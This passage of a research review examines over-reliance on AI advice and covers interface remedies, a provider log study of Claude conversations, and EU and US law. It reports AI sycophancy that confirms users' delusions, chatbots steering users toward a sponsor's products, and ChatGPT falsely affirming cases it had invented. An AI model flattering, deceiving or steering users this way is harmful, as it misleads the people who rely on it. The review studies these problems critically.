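| People with medical training, exam questions (Cheng, Chan and colleagues) | 45.7 | 57.5 | 65.0 |

By this measure, both patients and doctors missed more right answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance. This is mainly because the AI was better than they were at these tasks, so it was right in most disagreements. The trial with deliberate errors had the opposite result because the researchers had made half of the advice wrong. In practice, the balance depends on how often the AI is right about the actual patient, which is probably less often than on exam questions, because those already contain the relevant facts.

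A count of right answers also doesn't show how much harm each mistake does. For a patient, the most dangerous kind of over-reliance is accepting false reassurance. If a chatbot wrongly tells her to go to hospital, she may worry and waste a visit, but a doctor there can correct the mistake. If it wrongly tells her to stay at home, she may never get a second opinion, because seeing a doctor is often the only check available to her. She should therefore be quicker to accept advice to seek care than advice to wait, even if the chatbot is equally accurate in both cases.

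A doctor has more ways than a patient to check an AI's advice. She can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, and she knows which details the AI is missing. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis, her reputation may suffer, but the patient bears the physical harm and may not even know that an AI was involved. The patient is also the one harmed if the doctor ignores a correct diagnosis.

A patient who gets wrong advice from a chatbot and then sees a doctor is better protected if the doctor forms her own opinion first. If the doctor puts the same incomplete story into the same model, she will probably get the same wrong answer, and the patient will take it as confirmation.

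## Interface changes meant to reduce over-reliance

Most users can't check an AI's answer the way a doctor can check a diagnosis by ordering a test, so designers have tried to build checks into the assistant's interface. Some mark where an answer may be wrong, and others make users think before they accept it. These changes work if users reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice.

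Making people more sceptical of everything the assistant says fails this test. In the earlier example with 100 questions, suppose a warning made the user 10 percentage points less likely to accept the assistant's answer when the two disagreed. On average, it would prevent about one mistake but make her miss about three useful corrections.

General warnings may not make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people handle errors by AI advisers and found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Describing where a particular system tends to fail seemed more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

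### Highlighting doubtful numbers

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance on a language model and then tested a remedy. In spring 2023, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5 to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and those with the language model took about half as long. The fifth pair included a Toyota whose cargo space the model often got wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the model, where all 27 people who received a wrong answer followed it.

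In the second experiment, 120 people made three such choices with a tool based on GPT-3. A language model calculates a probability for each piece of text it might write next, and a low probability for a number means that the model could easily have written a different one. One group saw no highlighting, another saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less marked in red, and a third also saw the other numbers marked in green. On the hard choice, 26% of people without highlighting were right, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on the two easy choices stayed high in all groups, so the colours did not noticeably discourage people from accepting right answers. The main drawback was the extra time people took, because most who saw a red number asked a further question.

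The conditions were ideal for highlighting, however. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair of cars. That first answer was therefore often wrong and marked in red, and anyone who asked again would probably get the right figure. In ordinary use, a model can assign high confidence to a wrong number, which would then appear in green, and it may repeat the mistake when asked again. A green mark could also discourage people from checking. Spatharioti and colleagues also cite an experiment in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to change worked better than highlighting the code in which the model had low confidence.

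### Admitting uncertainty in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in its answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with a fictional AI search engine. People had less confidence in the AI, and relied on it less, when its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". Although they could also look things up elsewhere, people with the AI were less accurate overall than people without it, as Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) point out in *The Decision to Verify*.

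The exact phrase a model uses to express confidence makes a large difference to how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people decided whether to rely on a model's answer to a trivia question or look it up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses neither doubt nor certainty.

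Such strong reactions help only if the assistant expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It begins 24 of its answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and the rest with "I would answer it's". If 16 of the 24 doubtful answers are wrong, people who react as above accept 17% of its wrong answers and 62% of its right ones. If it expresses doubt at random, they accept 53% of each, so they avoid some mistakes but reject right answers at the same rate as wrong ones.

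Spatharioti and colleagues cite research showing that models' confidence does not always match their accuracy, particularly on complex questions. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which adjusting explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy. Microsoft's guide for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with real users.

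### Sources and explanations

Links to sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an August 2024 study with 308 participants. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers prepared its replies with GPT-4o and the AI search engine Perplexity.

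When the assistant gave only an answer, people agreed with 67.2% of its right answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones. They probably agreed more with the wrong ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the assistant's mistakes often matched what people already thought. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 78.2% and with wrong answers to 82.8%. Adding sources instead raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. With both, people agreed with 79.9% of right answers and 76.9% of wrong ones, so the explanation undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers that sources alone had produced.

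People opened a source for only about a quarter of the replies that included sources. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who opened them could often find the mistake. But sources also made people more confident in their final answer when the assistant was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without sources). A misleading source would add to this confidence without helping people find the mistake. Doctors in the dermatology study, for instance, resisted only about a third of wrong answers when they thought a cited source supported the answer.

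Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them in Brazil. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. If newer models contradict themselves less often, their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

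In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people who had finished high school to judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to very hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. People accepted 74.0% and 58.0% with an explanation that argued for the answer, and 75.0% and 54.0% with the model's reasoning trace, the text it had produced while working on the problem. With arguments both for and against the answer, people accepted 67.7% of right answers and only 46.9% of wrong ones.

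According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness". The results don't support this for traces, which left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Each group also judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the fall to 46.9% could be due to chance. Arguments on both sides are promising but need a larger test. They may also be less popular. People said the one-sided explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided one. Yet a different model generated the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not show how the AI had reached its answer.

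### Making users answer first or wait

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first or delaying the AI's. People who have already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs in an experiment on nutrition decisions. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designs reduced over-reliance but that people rated them less favourably.

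Liu and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing takes mental effort and can also lead to under-reliance. Under-reliance seems plausible, since people tend to give their own first estimate too much weight. In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a related idea with a language model whose advice on logic and estimation problems implied the answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. They also tested disclaimers and highlighting. Palod and colleagues report that these measures reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, so the measures seem to have made people reject about as much good advice as bad.

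Answering before seeing the AI's reply offers limited protection. The dermatology doctors answered every question alone first, and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw the reply immediately, so we can't tell whether answering first helped. A short wait isn't enough to prevent over-reliance either. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on the assistant's reply before they could judge it, and many still accepted faulty replies.

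### Questions that clarify and questions that prompt reasoning

That experiment tested the clarifying questions that assistants increasingly ask before they answer. Each of the 180 participants judged three plans for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. One plan met all the stated requirements, and the other two each broke one. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the smart lock herself. It would then recommend a lock she could install herself, but it would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one week.

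People who had answered clarifying questions accepted 76% of the good plans unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group. Some of this increase was justified, because the plans suited their preferences better. Requests for changes based purely on taste fell from 19% to 11%. But this group also accepted more of the faulty plans (52% compared with 39%). They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each reply instead of 81, and felt less need to double-check it.

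The increase in acceptance of faulty plans came mostly from plans with a fault in a topic the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of these plans and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regarded a topic as settled once they had discussed it, or were reassured to see their own preference in the reply. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. People felt that the assistant understood them better but did not report trusting it more in general.

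Clarifying questions, such as whether the woman with £10,000 prefers to invest monthly or all at once, help the assistant learn what the user wants. Other questions prompt the user to reason, such as whether a fund's good result last year makes a good result next year more likely. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, questions that prompt reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims. Zheng and colleagues cite this experiment and suggest that an assistant could combine the two kinds of question by asking the user, after it has answered, to compare its plan with her requirements.

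### Detecting over-reliance during the chat

A safeguard that applies to everyone also slows down people who are already careful. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for signs of over-reliance that a system could respond to while someone is working. They recorded 77 participants' clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, split the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, and used a program to group similar segments. They kept 54 of the 154 groups as reliable, and 18 of these were clearly linked to high or low over-reliance.

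While planning a trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot typically copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the quiz, where people ranked items by importance, those who relied on the chatbot heavily went back to it for each item, while the others read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

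Liu and colleagues propose a response to each sign. For example, if a user pastes a long passage, the system could highlight the names and numbers in it and look for evidence elsewhere. If the user keeps sending similar questions, the system could point out the repetition and suggest another source. They did not test these responses, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

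A larger problem is that the chatbot's answers contained planted errors in every task. The signs may therefore show only that someone uses a chatbot heavily, which would be sensible if its answers were right. Pasting a correct paragraph takes the same movements as pasting a false one. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. A system that responded to these signs alone would often interrupt people needlessly, and it would have to record everything they do on the page.

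### Comparing the effects on right and wrong advice

For four of the experiments, one can compare how a change affected acceptance of right and wrong advice, in percentage points:

| Change to the interface | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green highlighting (Spatharioti and colleagues) | No clear change | −32 |
| Sources (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | +6 | −10 |
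| Explanation (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | +11 | +5 |
| Sources and explanation (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | +13 | −1 |
| One-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | +14 | +4 |
| Reasoning trace (Palod and colleagues) | +15 | 0 |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | +7 | −7 |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | +15 | +13 |

The figure for highlighting is the change in wrong choices on the hard pair of cars, although not everyone received a wrong answer to reject. The tasks differ too much to rank the interface changes. Still, sources and two-sided arguments both increased acceptance of correct advice and reduced acceptance of incorrect advice, although the evidence for two-sided arguments is weak.

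A remedy that fails the test can still make people more accurate overall. Based on the figures from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations increase the number of right answers if the assistant is right more than about 30% of the time, and add about 9 right answers in 100 if it is right 90% of the time. Designers therefore have a good reason to include explanations, even though they make the remaining mistakes more dangerous. Sources are safer where one mistake can do great harm.

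### When reliance is warranted

All these experiments judge reliance by whether the advice was right. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that this is not enough, because a person can accept a right answer for a bad reason, such as its confident tone. In their view, reliance on an answer is warranted only if the user has adequate grounds for it. This requires three things of the system:

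- It indicates the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on, and continues to do so when she asks again.
- It lets her inspect what supports the answer, question it and have it corrected.
- It takes her knowledge and needs seriously, whoever she is.

Meeting one of the three requirements well can't make up for failing another. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate the first with two American lawyers who gave a court a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one lawyer asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. For the second, they cite a test of three legal research tools that gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited a real case that did not support the claim, and a lawyer could discover this only by reading the case. For the third, they cite a test in which models gave fuller medical guidance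 when the question seemed to come from a doctor than from a patient, although the clinical facts were the same.

One proposal, "calibrated friction", is that an interface should slow the user down more when relying on the answer is riskier. A well-supported answer to a trivial question shouldn't slow the user down at all. If the evidence is weak or the consequences are serious, the system might ask the user to open a source or confirm that they have checked a claim.

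The amount of friction should depend on how much the user could lose. Suppose a recommendation has a 5% chance of being seriously wrong, and a check would catch half of such mistakes. If a mistake would cost the woman with the savings £600, the check saves her £15 on average, which is probably worth ten minutes. On a purchase where she could lose at most £20, the same check saves her at most 50p on average. Forcing her to make it would be an annoyance, and Karnatak and colleagues themselves call excessive friction paternalistic.

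They also note that slowing people down does not help those who spend the extra time studying the wrong thing. Someone who rereads a misleading citation, for example, may only become surer of the mistake. They therefore want friction to depend on evidence such as whether the sources agree, rather than on the model's stated confidence.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and its requirements are demanding. A person who can't follow a chain of reasoning may still do best to trust an adviser with an excellent record, just as most patients trust a surgeon. The requirements are more convincing for the professional work that Karnatak and colleagues mainly have in mind, where a lawyer or doctor can check the advice and has a duty to do so. Being able to question an answer also gives users little protection if they can only question the chatbot that gave it. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants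 did this, and the chatbot talked them out of their doubts.

### Why users and providers may resist friction

The people who most need to check a chatbot's answers may be the least willing to do so. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 199 people answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself, so an optional link or button for checking answers will mostly serve people who would have checked anyway.

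Providers also have reasons to avoid friction. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the assistant that asked clarifying questions, although they checked its replies less and accepted more faulty ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that raters are biased against uncertain text, so training on human ratings can also discourage useful expressions of doubt. Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's own adviser is unlikely to highlight its doubtful words or point out that it has no data.

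None of these studies measured whether people stop using an assistant that slows them down, so the loss to providers is plausible but untested. Some ways of slowing people down may bother them little. In the highlighting experiment, people rated their experience at 4.2 out of 5 without colours and 3.7 to 3.9 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If the assistant slowed people down only before the few decisions with serious consequences, most conversations would feel the same.

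### Remedies against an adviser with another aim

Highlighting and expressions of doubt address only error. If a bank instructs its chatbot to promote a fund, the model can have high confidence in every word and number of its recommendation. Nothing would then be highlighted in red, and a user who has learned to look for red might trust the advice more. Clarifying questions could also increase over-reliance, because a buyer who feels understood may look less closely at what the seller recommends. Nobody has tested this with a seller's chatbot. Detecting over-reliance from users' behaviour helps only if the provider wants to reduce it, and a seller could use the same signals to find its most compliant customers.

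Sources can help users evaluate a seller's advice if they lead to information the seller doesn't control, such as an independent comparison of fees. They are less useful when the advice is accurate but selective, because checking them will confirm every statement. Showing arguments for and against a recommendation could reveal what such advice leaves out, but only if the seller's chatbot doesn't write both sides. For example, the models that promoted sponsored books readily criticized the other books. Stating the adviser's aim addresses the conflict of interest more directly, though it doesn't tell the user whether a particular recommendation is bad.

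Answering first may be the most useful of these remedies against both error and a conflict of interest, because the user can do it without the provider's help. The woman with £10,000 could decide that she wants 20% in shares before she opens the chatbot, and keep the figure to herself so that a sycophantic assistant can't just agree with it. If the chatbot recommends 60%, she will notice the gap. She still has to ask someone else to find out whether the gap reflects better information or the bank's interest.

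## Oversight by providers and by law

A provider can search millions of conversations for signs of over-reliance, while each user sees only her own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential".

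The analysis ran in three steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks.
3. Opus summarised the flagged conversations and a program grouped similar summaries, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

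| Risk | What counts as severe | Severe cases (% of conversations) | Signs that the harm occurred (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Value judgements not her own | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01 and 0.076 | None found |
| Actions against her values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01 and 0.076 | 0.018 |

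Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could seriously distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software.

False beliefs came mostly from sycophancy. Claude seldom made things up, but it often confirmed what users already suspected, such as that relatives or government agencies were following them. In other conversations, users asked Claude to write messages to partners or family, sent them, and later said "it wasn't me".

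The rates are rough estimates. People also rated some of the conversations, and Opus was within one level of their rating more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The categories also don't match over-reliance exactly. If someone lets Claude plan her career and is happy with the result, the conversation still counts as risky, although Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not harmful in itself.

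### The trend and the ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it either. The people who give ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and personal conversations make up more of the rated conversations.

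Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that carried any of the three risks, even when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. They gave fewer thumbs up when they had acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. Providers can use ratings to find advice that people regret, but not to find false beliefs, because people who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false.

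Training on such ratings could reward the wrong replies, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way hardly changed the share that were disempowering.

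### What the logs cannot show

A log ends when the user closes the chat. If the woman with £10,000 thanks the assistant and buys a fund, no one can tell from the log whether she lost money or would have chosen better alone. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time. They consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because many people never return to say that the advice was bad.

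The log also contains only the user's side of a story. When Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulative, neither Claude nor the model that rates the conversation has the partner's account. The rating model is also a Claude model, so the two may make the same mistakes. If both are wrong about a medicine in the same way, the rating model will not flag the error.

Goal divergence is even harder to find this way. A recommendation that a seller told the assistant to make can look like any other, and the sample came from Anthropic's own app, where no bank or shop writes the system prompt. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the analysis, but only a provider has the conversations needed to do so.

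### What providers promise, and how to test it

Providers also publish rules for their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should not foster reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions and not volunteer its own opinion. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda and tell it not to flatter them.

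OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its replies. Both promises concern the companies' own apps, so a bank that builds a chatbot on one of their models can still have it present the bank's funds. It takes judgement to decide when this starts to work against the customer.

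Outsiders can test some of these promises by asking many questions and changing one detail at a time. To test even-handedness, they can pose as users with opposite opinions and ask a model the same contested question, as Pradhan and colleagues did. To test for sponsored influence, they can change only the sponsor. Suppose an auditor sends 400 requests with fund A as the sponsor and 400 with fund B. If the assistant recommends fund A in 55% of the first group and 45% of the second, the gap is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 requests in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance.

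Although an auditor can't change the system prompt of a real bank's chatbot, she could ask the chatbot and its underlying model the same questions. If only the chatbot recommends the bank's funds over others, the bank's instructions are the likely cause. She would have to repeat the test regularly, because the bank can rewrite those instructions at any time.

The promise about reliance is the hardest to test from outside, because whether it is kept depends on what a person would endorse on reflection. An auditor would have to ask real users weeks later, when they know more about how the advice turned out.

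### The EU AI Act

A provider must follow a law until legislators change it, but can change its own rules at any time. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It does not cover a British bank that serves only customers in Britain, so we will assume for now that the woman with the savings lives in Ireland.

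The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed parts of it. Three articles bear on advice:

| Article | Whom it binds | When it applies | Advice it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, manipulative techniques | Providers of any AI system, and organisations that use one | Since 2 February 2025 | Honest errors, and persuasion that does no significant harm |
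| 50(1), telling people that they face an AI | Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Since 2 August 2026 | Slanted advice from a chatbot that users know to be an AI |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Most advice that chatbots give to private users |

The dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the service updated in October 2026.

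Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

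This ban probably wouldn't cover the bank's chatbot. With the fees in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the worse fund would have cost her about £230 on £10,000, and a court might not consider that significant harm. A chatbot that gives true but selective reasons also may not count as deceptive. The article also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The models that recommended payday lenders to a person in serious financial trouble come much closer to breaching this second ban. The Omnibus added bans that apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material, not advice.

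Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the 2026 changes did not postpone this duty. The changes only gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated text, images and sound as such.

In the opinion experiment, a label with this information made no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor but do not cover chatbots. A similar rule could require chatbots to state whom they serve and what they are instructed to achieve. Since a company could misreport its instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

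Article 14 is the only one of the three that mentions over-reliance. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can override or stop them. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Diagnostic software can also qualify if it counts as a medical device.

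If the woman applies for a loan, the article will protect her from a bank clerk who accepts a computer's credit score too readily. But investment advice to private customers is not on the list, so the article won't protect her from accepting the chatbot's advice on a fund too readily. The same goes for a patient who asks a general chatbot about a headache.

Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of over-reliance may do little to prevent it. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still followed planted errors. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human oversight can be formally in place while reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree. They recommend making reviewers justify important decisions in their own words, which would at least show whether they had looked at anything besides the score. Article 14 also names only the risk of relying too much on AI, although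 a clerk who overrides a sound credit score on a hunch can harm an applicant too.

Providers do not yet have an official standard that spells out how to comply. European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management. The Omnibus also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding, and the duty still does not cover customers.

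The EU's AI Office generally enforces the rules for assistants that run on their provider's own model, such as ChatGPT. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, national authorities are responsible. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on Article 50 and on which systems count as high-risk.

### Consumer protection in the United States

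In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on an older, more general rule against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

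A bank that called its chatbot's advice independent while instructing it to sell the bank's funds would probably be deceiving its customers. If the bank disclosed its interest, the deception claim would be much weaker, even if customers followed the chatbot just as often. The rule on unfairness might still apply, though the bank could argue that customers were free to compare fees. Neither rule easily covers unintended errors, or opinions that the model picked up in training, unless the company has made claims about accuracy or neutrality.

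In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as part of an inquiry it began that summer, but declined to say more (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An unnamed source told Curi (2026) that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

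None of this shows that the FTC is looking into slanted or sycophantic advice, though the marketing documents could become relevant if a company advertised its assistant as more reliable or impartial than it was. The agency is still gathering evidence and has not found that anyone broke the law.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders.

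These cases may test whether sycophancy can violate consumer law. The states will find it easier to show that ChatGPT was agreeable, since OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for that reason. They will find it harder to show that this caused a particular person's harm, because people who already hold delusions may seek out more agreement.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would go beyond banning deception and require assistants to serve their users. American investment advisers already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first and requires them to remove any conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to consent. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies should owe similar duties to the people whose data they hold. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in *AI Loyalty*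 (2020).

The argument for a duty of loyalty is that users depend on advice they can't judge. A client hires an investment adviser because she can't judge investments herself, so she can't judge the adviser either. The law therefore places a duty of loyalty on the adviser. Users of an AI assistant are in much the same position, and they can't see its instructions. A duty of loyalty would also cover advice that is accurate but selective, which a ban on false statements does not.

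However, the advisers' rule lets an adviser keep a conflict of interest that the client has accepted, and a chatbot rule copied from it would allow the same. That consent does little to protect clients if a notice barely changes what they choose. A stricter duty would forbid the bank's chatbot to favour the bank's funds even with the client's consent, or forbid the bank to present the chatbot as an adviser.

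The main objection is that nobody has clearly defined loyalty for an assistant. If it means doing what the user asks, a sycophantic assistant counts as loyal. Defining it by the user's approval also fails, because users of Claude gave high ratings to conversations that may have misled them. If it means doing what is good for the user, the assistant has to decide what that is, which again raises the worry about paternalism. When a user asks about a quarrel with her sister, most people would not want the assistant to be so loyal to her that it ignored the sister's interests.

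Loyalty is also difficult to check, because a fund can lose money after a loyal assistant recommends it or do well after a disloyal one does. A regulator can ask a human adviser to explain a recommendation, but a model's account of its own reasons may not be accurate. Another objection to Balkin's proposal, which Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019, is that a company also owes duties to its shareholders, who may profit from what a loyal adviser would avoid.

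The law could avoid much of this with a narrower duty requiring that an assistant's recommendation stay the same when only the seller's profit changes. Regulators could check compliance by swapping sponsors across many requests, without deciding what is good for anyone. This duty would not stop sycophancy or honest mistakes, but it would cover the conflict of interest that users are least able to detect.

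### Verifying assistants as sources of knowledge

Even a perfectly loyal assistant can be wrong. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) ask when people have good reason to believe what an AI tells them. They point out that nobody can master every subject, so everyone relies on scientists, journalists and other experts. As AI systems take over some of these roles, people need good reasons to trust them too.

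Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI should demonstrate its competence, make its claims falsifiable, and show intellectual virtues, all in ways that others can verify. They also call for technical systems that record where information came from. They set aside whether an AI really has beliefs, since its effect on people's knowledge is the same either way.

All of the researchers work at Google, which sells such systems, so users would have more reason to trust tests run by an independent body. That body could keep its test questions secret, so that developers couldn't train models on them, and repeat the tests after each update. It would also have to test the assistant with real users, because people using the models in Bean and colleagues' trial did much worse than the models did alone.

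An overall score could still mislead. Suppose a bank's assistant answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and 40 of its 50 mistakes are among the 100 questions about the bank's own products. It is right on 98.9% of the other questions but only 60% of those about products the bank earns money from. A certificate giving its accuracy as 95% would be correct, but would encourage customers to trust the assistant too much on questions about those products. A verifier should therefore publish separate results for each subject and for questions in which the operator has a financial interest.

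A verifier has no list of right answers to contested questions. It can check whether an assistant reports the facts correctly and presents the main positions fairly, but it can't certify that shares are a better choice than property for someone with £10,000 to invest.
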